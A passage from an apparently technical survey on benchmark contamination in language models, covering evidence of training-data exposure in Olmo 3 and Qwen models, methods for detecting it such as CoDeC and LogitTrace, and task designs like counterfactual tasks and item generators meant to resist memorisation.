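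The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how duplicates are counted. It dropped to 28.4% when the researchers examined only the closest text for each problem. They also counted some training problems that contained the test problem or were part of it, which are duplicates only in a loose sense. However, a full search of the base model's training data would probably find more duplicates.

Contamination on this scale need not explain much of a model's score. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, was fine-tuned in three stages and scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. The exact copies were in the data for the third stage, and the researchers found no duplicates in the data for the second, so the larger increase came from training without any known duplicates. The final score was also lower than the share of problems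 with exact copies, so the model had evidently not memorised all the answers it was trained on.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on either exact copies or reworked versions of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. One of their benchmarks was the murder mysteries from MuSR, long stories in which the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's training data. In the table below, the reworked versions tell a new story with the same logic for MuSR, are paraphrases for ZebraLogic, and include different Python solutions for MBPP. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

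| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Reworked: trained half | Reworked: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR stories it had never seen in any form, as much as it did on the stories it had trained on. But it did not improve on True Detective, another benchmark of mystery stories. It had become good at MuSR's particular kind of problem, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation, as one would expect from task contamination.

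How far the benefit of exposure spreads to new items depends on the benchmark. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems improved scores almost entirely on the half used in training, which looks like ordinary memorisation. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on a version that also shuffled the clues and substituted categories made the model worse.

Besides the test problems, the fine-tuning data also contained reasoning for each answer, written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. A better teacher model led to larger gains on MuSR, so the improvement on new stories may come partly from learning how a stronger model approaches them. Duplicates of test problems on the web don't usually come with reasoning of this quality.

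A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They therefore made four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR stories and included all 500 in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. Olmo 3 scored 50.0% after clean fine-tuning. After contaminated fine-tuning, it scored 66.4% on the stories with duplicates and 54.4% on the others. Contamination also raised Qwen3's score on the stories with duplicates, but not on the others. In later runs, the gain on stories without duplicates was clearer, at 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and 9.9 for Qwen3.

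This dose is probably not realistic for puzzles. The estimate comes from short Python exercises, which thousands of people have written independently, whereas the same search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment is better evidence of the effect a small amount of contamination can have than of how much contamination is typical.

### Qwen models and mathematics benchmarks

Exposure also differs between model families. The best-documented case is the Qwen models' exposure to mathematics problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* is one of two 2025 papers that examine it.

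That paper reports that, when given the beginning of a problem from an older benchmark, Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct the end, while a Llama 3 model almost never could. Mathematical skill alone is unlikely to explain this, because a model can be good at solving problems without knowing how a particular problem was worded.

The same paper reports that Qwen3 models score highly on two older sets, MATH-500 and AMC-23, but much lower on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. It treats the drop as a sign that the older sets were in the training data. The drop is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test because AIME problems are also harder.

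*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines why reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 even when the rewards were unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Reinforcement learning normally strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The paper's explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, so almost any further training could help it recall the answers. To test this, the researchers repeated the training on a newly generated set of problems, RandomCalculation. The model now improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random or incorrect rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

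This fits the contamination explanation well, but the two experiments differ in more than exposure. The new problems are a different kind from those in MATH-500. The model also solved them so rarely at first that a plain right-or-wrong reward did not work, and the researchers had to give it more detailed feedback. Still, the result and the reconstruction test together make it hard to treat MATH-500 as new to Qwen2.5.

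It is less clear what such exposure teaches a model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained models from scratch on web text containing varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. More copies led to higher scores, but the paper attributes the gains to superficial memorisation, not generalisation. This differs from what Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR. The models trained on MATH had at most 344 million parameters, which may be too few to learn much mathematics from a test set beyond its wording.

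### Using a public benchmark in a probing study

A researcher who picks a public benchmark for a probing study should assume that the model has seen problems of that type, unless the benchmark is newer than the training data or she has better evidence. She doesn't have to assume that the model recalls each answer, because Olmo 3 still failed most ZebraLogic problems after training on copies of many of them.

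Testing the probe on held-out items doesn't solve the contamination problem, because it doesn't change what the language model was trained on. Generating new items with the benchmark's own software has a similar weakness, since training on some MuSR stories made Olmo 3 much better at unseen ones.

Comparing model families is also risky. Suppose a probe recovers the intermediate steps of MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5 but not from Llama 3. The difference could come from how the models represent mathematics, or from the problems being in one model's training data. Developers may also have trained one model more heavily on similar exercises without including any test items. A researcher could repeat the comparison on newly written problems, and if the difference disappears, exposure is the more likely explanation.

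A public benchmark can still be clean for a particular model, as MuSR appears to be for Olmo 3, based on a search of part of the model's training data. Known contamination can also be useful. For example, a researcher could probe Olmo 3 separately on ZebraLogic puzzles that have exact copies in the training data and on those for which the search found none. She would have to compare puzzles of the same size, because larger grids are more likely to have copies. A difference between the groups would suggest that recall of particular puzzles affects the probe, but no difference would not rule out task contamination.

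## Testing whether a model has seen a task

Researchers can check a candidate task for contamination before training any probes. Some methods need the whole training text, while others need only the model's probabilities or a release date. Nearly all test for exposure to particular texts, so they are better at showing whether a model has seen specific test items than whether it has seen the task.

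### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to search the training text for the test items, which is possible only with an open-data model. In a word-overlap search, a program cuts each item into short overlapping runs of words and lists every training passage that contains one. For the Ana puzzle, searching for an eight-word run such as "Ben lives in the middle house, Cleo lives" would find a copy on a web forum, but not the reworded version about three neighbours. Shorter runs would match more rewordings, but a phrase like "lives in the" also appears in many unrelated texts.

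A check that misses reworded test questions can overlook a badly inflated score. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers added paraphrased questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to the training data of Llama 2. The model's accuracy on MMLU rose from between 45% and 55% to nearly 89%, almost as high as GPT-4's.

A search by meaning, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo 3's data, can find paraphrases. But whoever judges the closest matches may be too strict or too lenient, and a search of only part of the text can easily miss duplicates. If three paraphrases of a puzzle are scattered at random through a training text, a search of 1% of it has a 97% chance (0.99³) of finding none of them.

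### Comparing dates

When the training text is secret, researchers can use Li and Flanigan's method, which takes almost no effort. They count an item as unseen if it is newer than the model's training cut-off, the date its developer stopped collecting text.

Comparing a dataset's release date with a model's training cut-off fails when the dataset contains older material, such as questions taken from earlier exams, so researchers should date the items as well as the dataset. Developers may also train a model on text from after its stated cut-off. Even when the dates are accurate, a model may have seen the same type of task in older items. The 2025 AIME problems were new that year, but a model could have been trained on AIME problems going back to 1983.

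### Completion tests

Golchin and colleagues gave GPT-4 a completion test, in which the model is shown the start of an item and has to reproduce the rest. The researcher doesn't need the training text or the model's probabilities. Each item gets a yes or no, and a yes is strong evidence that the model has seen the item if the missing part is long and hard to guess.

Some items are easier to guess than they look. He et al. assembled "clean" mathematics problems from datasets that they say came out after the models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B still completed 11.6% of these problems exactly. Either the endings were predictable or some of the problems were older than their datasets.

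A failed completion is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a model can train on an item without memorising its wording. The test also depends on the item's exact wording. When He et al. had another model paraphrase problems that Qwen2.5-7B could complete exactly, the completion test flagged only 16.7% of the paraphrases.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, mention some variants. One gives the model only a benchmark's name and asks for its questions. Another compares the probability of a benchmark's items in their published order and in a shuffled order. A model trained on the published file should give the published order a higher probability. Easy items don't skew this comparison, because they are equally easy in both orders, but it can't detect items that were copied into the training text individually.

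### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The researcher needs the text and the probability the model gives to each of its tokens, which any open-weight model provides. The simplest version computes the average loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so the researcher classifies a text as seen if its loss is below some threshold.

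The usual error is to mistake easy text for seen text. A plainly worded puzzle has a low loss even if the model was not trained on it. Several methods try to correct for this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that subtracts the loss of a smaller reference model that has memorised little. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size. A third, Min-K%, averages over only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few very improbable ones. The problem can still be severe. On Qwen3-8B, a loss-based test in He and colleagues' comparison flagged 70.0% of the contaminated problems but also 39.7% of the clean ones.

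Many published methods for detecting whether a model has seen a text reported good results. They usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, report that two early papers on language models reached AUCs of up to 80%, and that at least ten new methods appeared in 2024 alone. To test such a method, researchers need texts they know the model has or hasn't seen. Most used older texts from sources like Wikipedia as the seen set and texts from after the model's cut-off as the unseen set.

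The seen and unseen texts in these datasets differ in more than membership. An article about an event in 2024 can't have been in the training data of a 2023 model, and a classifier can recognise it from its vocabulary. Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone, without access to the language model, and on six such datasets it often separated seen from unseen texts better than the published methods did. A high AUC on these datasets is therefore not evidence that a method detects membership.

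*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested the problem more directly with the Pythia models by comparing Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. Neither set was in the training data, but Min-K% still classified the older text as seen because it was detecting when the text was written. Moving the boundary to a later year doesn't help, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* warns that WikiMIA-24, an updated version of a popular Wikipedia test set, probably has the same flaw as the original.

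*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that even when the two sets have matching dates, small differences in how researchers collect them can reveal which set a text came from. Sets that look alike on average may still contain unusual texts that are easy to assign to the correct set.

The criticism so far concerns the evidence for these methods, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also gives reasons to doubt that the methods themselves work. A large model usually trains on a huge dataset, often in a single pass, so one text may leave little trace. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases, which blurs the distinction between them. This applies strongly to logic puzzles, because an unseen puzzle about a row of houses may consist almost entirely of sentences that appeared in other puzzles in the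 model's training data.

Meeus and colleagues recommend evaluating methods on randomised data. Researchers can use an open-data model whose developers randomly held out part of the text, insert unique random sequences before training, or fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset. These designs are sound, but they don't show how well a method works on a Llama or Qwen model, whose training data is secret. Researchers who have a random held-out split usually also have the training text and can search it.

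### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues designed CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, to test a whole dataset instead of a single text. It needs a collection of items and the model's token probabilities, and it has four steps:

1. Compute the model's average log-probability per token on an item x by itself.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of x and compute the average for x again.
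3. Subtract the first value from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for all N items and report the share for which Δ is negative.

As a formula, with 1[…] equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the score is

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

Zawalski and colleagues ignore the first ten tokens of x, where the switch between texts could distort the result, and average Δ over five random choices of the extra item.

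An extra item normally helps because it shows the model the dataset's format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset already has this information, so it should gain little. Zawalski and colleagues argue that the extra item also disrupts recall of a memorised sequence, which would explain why the model's confidence falls instead of staying level. When they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its attention narrowed to a few tokens within each problem and it nearly stopped using the context.

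Golchin and colleagues found that examples from the same dataset helped GPT-4 complete memorised items, which seems to conflict with the argument that context disrupts recall. The experiments differ in many ways, including the number of examples (CoDeC normally adds only one), but it is not obvious that context should always disrupt recall.

Here is an invented dataset of five puzzles, using natural logarithms:

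| Puzzle | Alone | After another puzzle | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.80 | +0.30 |
| 2 | −1.40 | −1.55 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −1.90 | −1.70 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| 5 | −2.30 | −2.05 | +0.25 |

Confidence falls on two of the five puzzles, so the score is 40%. The model is unusually confident about puzzle 4 when it is presented alone, and its confidence falls most on that puzzle when the context changes, which might be a sign of recall. But the score only counts the direction of each change and applies to the dataset as a whole. Five items are also far too few, because changing the sign of one Δ would move the score by 20 points. With 100 items, the margin of error around 40% would be about 10 points either way.

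Zawalski and colleagues validated CoDeC on 13 models with known training data, including Pythia and OLMo. Its AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the compression method, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain loss. Nearly all seen datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%, and the researchers treat scores in between as ambiguous.

This comparison has the weakness that Meeus and colleagues criticise. The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and the unseen ones were mostly newer benchmarks, books and documents. Benchmark items tend to share a format, so an extra item might help more with them whether or not the model had seen them.

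The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they use the same dataset before and after the model has seen it. The score rose above 90% in every run. Fine-tuning on paraphrases also raised the score on the originals. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, the score was also high on MMLU questions the model had not seen, but it rose only slightly on other question-answering benchmarks. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a dataset's particular kind of text. Its scores for OLMo 7B fit this interpretation, since they had nearly settled after about 2% of training, before the model had seen most of its data.

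A high score can come from familiarity with a kind of problem, which is partly an advantage for a probing study because such familiarity is a form of task contamination. However, a high score doesn't show that any test item was in the training data.

Zawalski and colleagues then applied CoDeC to more than 40 models, most of which have secret training data. Most scores on benchmarks were below 80%. The table shows some of them, as percentages:

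| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 problems | GSM8K training set | GSM8K test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 62 | 27 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 6 | 70 | 68 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61 | 6 | 68 | 45 | 11 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84 | 69 | 80 | 66 | 47 |

The Qwen2.5 scores drop sharply between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, as one would expect if the models had seen the older problems. Their MATH-500 scores are also far above Llama's, which agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen2.5 models could reconstruct problems from older benchmarks. But these scores are below 80%, so a researcher who relied on that threshold alone would not suspect contamination. Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models on the same dataset, including an older one like Pythia that can't have seen it.

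CoDeC can miss data that a model is known to have trained on. Qwen's developers deliberately trained Qwen2.5 on the GSM8K training set, leaving out questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a CoDeC score of 100% on the training set and 27% on the test set, which Zawalski and colleagues present as a success. The 72-billion-parameter model scored only 45% on the training set, which by their thresholds is no evidence of contamination. They suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. That may be right, but it means that a low score for a large model doesn't show that the data was absent from its training.

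A model can also score high on a dataset it has not seen. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, which came out after the model. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so chance alone could move a score by about 15 points. A more extreme case is GPT-OSS 20B, which scored over 99% on every dataset. Its developer had optimised it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it kept predicting the end of the text, and its confidence fell even when the extra text was identical to the item.

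Puzzles generated from a template are prone to the opposite error. Near-identical items score close to 0% whether or not the model has seen them, because each one makes the next much easier to predict. A thousand stories that differ only in their names and objects could therefore look clean even if the model had seen them. In another test, using the most similar item as context instead of a random one lowered the score on seen data from 83.7% to 52.8%. Added labels such as "Question:" can also lower the score, so researchers should test only the text that might have been in the training data.

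### LogitTrace and probing the same layers

He and colleagues look for contamination in the model's hidden states. Their method, LogitTrace, applies the logit lens at every layer, at the position where the model is about to produce the first token of a numerical answer. It keeps only the probabilities of the ten digits, rescaled to add up to 1. For each layer, it also records the highest probability, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), and the change in all twelve values since the previous layer. A small neural network takes these 24 numbers per layer and classifies the problem as contaminated or clean.

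The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when a problem was contaminated, while their preference built up more gradually on clean problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, LogitTrace flagged 95.6% of contaminated problems and 5.6% of clean ones. It still flagged 63.1% of the contaminated problems after they were paraphrased, many more than the completion test did, but only 20.0% after they were translated into French.

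The labels make these results hard to interpret. He et al. counted a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly, so the detector learned from heavily memorised problems and may do worse on those the model only partly memorised. The contaminated and clean problems also came from different datasets. If the contaminated ones were easier, the model might have decided early for that reason and not because it had seen them before. When He et al. applied a detector to MMLU's mathematics questions, the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on the flagged questions, but either contamination or easier questions could explain that gap.

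A further experiment avoids this confound by training a model repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. The share that LogitTrace flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, so exposure does change how the answer forms. But by then the model could reproduce 78.5% of the problems word for word, so at least a third of all the problems were memorised but not flagged.

These findings matter to anyone who probes the same layers. Suppose a probe can recover the cat's owner from layer 8 on recalled puzzles, but only from layer 20 on new ones. If 60% of the puzzles are recalled, the pooled accuracy will rise at layer 8, and the researcher may conclude that the model solves such puzzles early. She can check for this by plotting accuracy by layer separately for items that a detector flags and items that it doesn't. If "Ana" is the answer more often among familiar puzzles, a probe could also beat chance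 by detecting familiarity, without finding anything about houses.

How early the signal appears is less certain. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of contaminated items it catches, was 68.7% using only the first third of Qwen2.5-7B's layers and 95.2% using all of them. Other figures from He and colleagues imply that about two-thirds of the test problems were contaminated, in which case flagging every problem would give an F1 of about 80%. The early-layer score is therefore poor evidence by itself. Early commitment to an answer doesn't always indicate recall either. In the small addition model that Du and colleagues studied, the correct digit appeared first and the memorised one replaced it a layer later.

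### Interpreting a negative result

A negative result lowers the probability of exposure by an amount that depends on how often the test misses contaminated items:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that Qwen2.5-7B has seen a problem, and LogitTrace doesn't flag it. With the rates that He and colleagues report, the remaining probability is:

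| Wording of the test problem | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of exposure after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 95.6% | 5.6% | 4% |
| Paraphrased | 63.1% | 2.2% | 27% |
| Translated into French | 20.0% | 1.5% | 45% |

These figures are optimistic because the detection rates come from problems that the model had memorised well enough to complete. They still show how much the value of a negative result depends on the kind of contamination. A negative result can be good evidence that the model hasn't memorised an item's exact wording. It is weaker evidence that the training text contained no paraphrase, and in this case it is almost worthless for ruling out translations.

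No comparable detection rate exists for the task family. CoDeC comes closest, but its scores rose only slightly on benchmarks related to the one used in fine-tuning. A model trained on hundreds of house puzzles from other sources could have learned how to solve them and still get a low contamination score on a new collection. Running several tests doesn't solve this problem if they all depend on the wording or format of the items.

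A researcher who writes her own puzzles after a model is trained can be confident that the training data contained no exact copies, but she doesn't know whether it contained the same kind of problem. She can search openly available training data for tasks with similar rules, or run CoDeC on existing collections that resemble hers. A positive result would be a good reason to change the task, but a negative one would not show that the task is new to the model.

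## Building tasks that memorised data cannot solve

Since no test can show that a task is new to a model, some researchers design tasks for which a remembered answer is useless. They draw the symbols at random, change a convention that the usual answer depends on, rename everything in a known problem, or use a program to generate new items. Each method makes it hard for a model to recall particular items, but the methods differ in how familiar the task remains to the model.

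### Identity rules over random tokens

An identity rule specifies which positions in a sequence hold the same item. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used two such rules: ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished one. In this invented prompt, a slash marks a line break:

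lamp ^ river ^ lamp / cloud ^ fork ^ cloud / stone ^ apple ^

The answer is "stone". If the examples had followed the ABB pattern, it would have been "apple". Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, got 95% of such prompts right.

Like Niu and colleagues' random patterns, these prompts are almost certainly absent from any training text. A list of 72,000 tokens, about the size that Yang and colleagues released, gives roughly 10²⁹ prompts of this length for each rule. The model can't rely on associations between words either, because the program combines the words at random. But the model may have already learned the rule in training. English has plenty of ABA phrases, such as "face to face" and "day by day", so task contamination remains.

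Yang and colleagues traced the model's success to three groups of attention heads. These heads are parallel units in a layer's attention step, and each copies its own selection of information between tokens.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the two before it. At the second "lamp", they encode that the word has role A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the prompt to the third word of each example and predict which role comes next, here A.
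3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, "stone", and raise its probability.

To test whether a head encodes the role or the word, the researchers needed two prompts with the same answer in different roles. For example, "lamp ^ river ^ lamp / stone ^ apple ^" follows ABA, and "river ^ lamp ^ lamp / apple ^ stone ^" follows ABB. The answer to both is "stone", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head encodes the word, the answer should still be "stone", but if it encodes the role, the model should switch to "apple", which has role B in the first prompt. Their score for each head is

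[logit(apple) − logit(stone)] after copying − [logit(apple) − logit(stone)] before

where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule fixed and swapped the two words in the unfinished example.

Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the roles, although each of these analyses used only 20 prompts. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contain traces of the particular words.

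Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, looked for the same circuit in three smaller open-weight models while varying the number of examples. Gemma 2-2B completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly with one example and 99% with ten. More examples mostly strengthened heads that were already active. The leading symbolic induction head's score on ABB rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten, and at least four of the top five induction and retrieval heads stayed the same between consecutive example counts. Qwen 3-4B was noisier, and its leading heads changed more.

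Wessel then copied the circuit's activations from a ten-example prompt into prompts with one example or none. The table shows the percentage of ABA prompts that each model completed according to the rule.

| Model | One example | With circuit copied | With random heads copied | No examples | With circuit copied | With random heads copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
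| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 2.5 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

Some of this gain may come from copying the answer, since the two prompts end with the same unfinished example and the retrieval heads encode its words. A stricter version of the test copied only the activations of the symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with entirely different words. Accuracy with one example still rose to 54% for Gemma, 83% for Llama and 56% for Qwen. Those activations can't contain the answer, so they must contain some information about the rule.

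Wessel concludes that the examples amplify a circuit that had already formed in training. If so, a model can use that circuit to solve items that nobody has ever written down. For a probing study, this is still much better than recall, because the model has to work out the roles afresh in every prompt. But it would be wrong to say that the model learned the rule from two examples.

Random tokens also don't guarantee that a model uses roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small on ABA and ABB from scratch. They swapped the average activations for the two roles and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks that solved new prompts changed their answer this way only 5% of the time, so they were apparently relying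 on something other than roles. With 500 tokens or more, they did so close to 100% of the time.

In another version, every token appeared only as A or only as B during training. Networks with the small vocabulary failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, because the networks had learned which tokens went with which role. Researchers who generate such prompts should therefore use every token equally often in each role, since otherwise a probe could also predict the role from the token alone.

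### Changing a convention

Another way to make a remembered answer useless is to keep a familiar task and change one of its assumptions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call the results counterfactual tasks. They describe a task as a function of an input x and a set of conditions w:

y = f(x, w)

In the arithmetic example, f is addition, x is "27 + 62" and w is the number base. The answer is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A model that recalls the base-10 sum when asked for the base-9 one will answer 89, which lets the researcher spot the recall.

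Researchers changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on both versions. For example, they asked what Python programs would output if lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0, and what the coordinates of objects would be if north and south were swapped. The models mostly did better than chance on the changed versions but much worse than on the originals. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 scored over 95% on addition in base 10 and under 20% in base 9. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. These models date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

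Changing a task's conventions removes the benefit of having memorised ordinary items, but the changed task may also have appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues never claimed that base 9 was absent from that data, and they expect the web to contain drawings of rotated objects like those they asked for. Some of their changes also allow a shortcut. If a logic problem replaces "dogs" with "headphones" throughout, a model can swap "dogs" back in and recall the original solution.

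All four models in the study were closed, which limits its use for probing. The preprint, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), explains that the open models tried followed instructions so badly that their output often couldn't be read as an answer. Newer open-weight models follow instructions better, but researchers should still check that their chosen model can follow the changed instructions.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

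Researchers have disagreed sharply over how to interpret a drop in accuracy under a changed convention. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies between letter strings, such as "a b c" is to "a b d" as "i j k" is to what. Two pairs of critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, replied that similar problems might be in the training data. They tested GPT models with shuffled alphabets, as in this problem:

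Alphabet (in part): … k w b f z t … q a h v g m …

q a h v → q a h m

k w b f → ?

In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the answer replaces f with the letter two places after it, giving "k w b t". GPT models did worse on such problems than on problems using the ordinary alphabet. The critics took this as evidence that the models' earlier success depended on similarity to training data.

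Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. To solve these problems, a model has to count positions in a list, which language models are known to do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to find each letter's position. Its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of human participants, whereas without code it was significantly lower.

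They also checked whether GPT-4 might have seen the problems, which Hodel and West had published before its training cut-off. GPT-4 with code did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet as on the published problems. Without code, a version whose training cut-off came before the problems were published scored about the same as the newer one. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was recalling the published problems, but they don't rule out that it benefited from ordinary letter-string analogies in its training data.

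The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting, however. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but they let GPT-4 with code reason at length first and asked it again when it didn't give a definite answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from written reasoning. The best evidence for their explanation comes from problems that required extending a sequence by a two-place step. GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten of these wrong, and on those nine it hadn't used code to find the size of the step.

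In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave the models a simpler test, asking which letter came just before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. Accuracy was generally quite high, so the models could usually do this basic step. This weakens the counting explanation but doesn't refute it, because finding one neighbouring letter is easier than comparing several positions and then taking a two-place step. Neither side has shown how much of the drop was due to unfamiliarity and how much to extra work.

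### Renamed planning problems

Mystery Blocksworld changes the names in a planning problem called Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. For example, if block R is on block S, S is on the table, and the goal is to have S on R, the plan is to unstack R from S, put R down, pick S up and stack it on R. The mystery version keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. In an invented example, "R is on S" becomes "R admires S", and the plan becomes "release R from S, soothe R, wake S, bind S to R". The prompt explains when each action is possible and what it changes.

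Renaming the terms in a Blocksworld problem prevents a model from simply reciting a published plan. But the problem keeps the same structure, so a model that works out the correspondence can recognise the task, translate it back into blocks and use what it already knows. A fixed renaming also becomes less useful once people publish problems that use it, because later models may train on them. A researcher could avoid this by choosing new names at random for every prompt.

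The choice of new names also affects difficulty. Words like "soothe" have meanings that may mislead the model, while random strings may consist of tokens that were rare in its training data. Renaming is useful for probing because the original and renamed versions correspond step by step. The experimenter can label both with the same block positions and test whether a probe trained on one version works on the other.

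### Programs that write new items

A generator is a program that produces as many items as the researcher wants, with the correct answers. *Attend or Perish* (2025) presents six, partly because a fixed test set tends to leak. It cites evidence that BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, was in the training data of recent models, including Qwen. One of its generators makes up a translation table and a string to translate:

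B1 E0 D1 A1 C0 ABBEDACABCD → 11101101101

Here B stands for 1, E for 0, and so on. The researcher can vary the symbols and the length. Other generators produce sums, strings to reverse, and instructions for storing, flipping and reading bits in a small memory.

A generator with enough possible items almost eliminates exact contamination, but the items may still be of a kind the model has seen before. In *Attend or Perish*, a small pretrained Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on translation tables got 100% of new items right, while a model with the same architecture trained from scratch got 4%. The pretrained model evidently benefited from its earlier training, although this could reflect a general skill rather than experience with translation tables. It got 0% on items outside the range used in fine-tuning, so new items can be much easier when the generator's settings stay the same.

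The effect of familiarity within a task family is clearer with the Caesar ciphers that Musawi and Lu (2025) used in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. These ciphers shift every letter a fixed number of places, so a shift of 1 turns "ab" into "bc". A shift of 3 is the most common on the web. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o encoded or decoded without any error, with 25 texts for each figure.

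| Task | Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Real words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decoding | Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encoding | Real words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding | Nonsense words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Musawi and Lu attribute the differences to contamination and argue that nonsense words are no harder, since the same letter mapping applies. This argument overlooks that, when decoding, a model that recognises most of a real word can correct a wrong letter, which it can't do with nonsense. Encoding gives better evidence, because the output looks like nonsense whether or not the input does. GPT-4o encoded 64% of the real-word texts with a shift of 3 and none with a shift of 6 or 9. Familiarity with common words encoded with the common shift of 3 would explain this.

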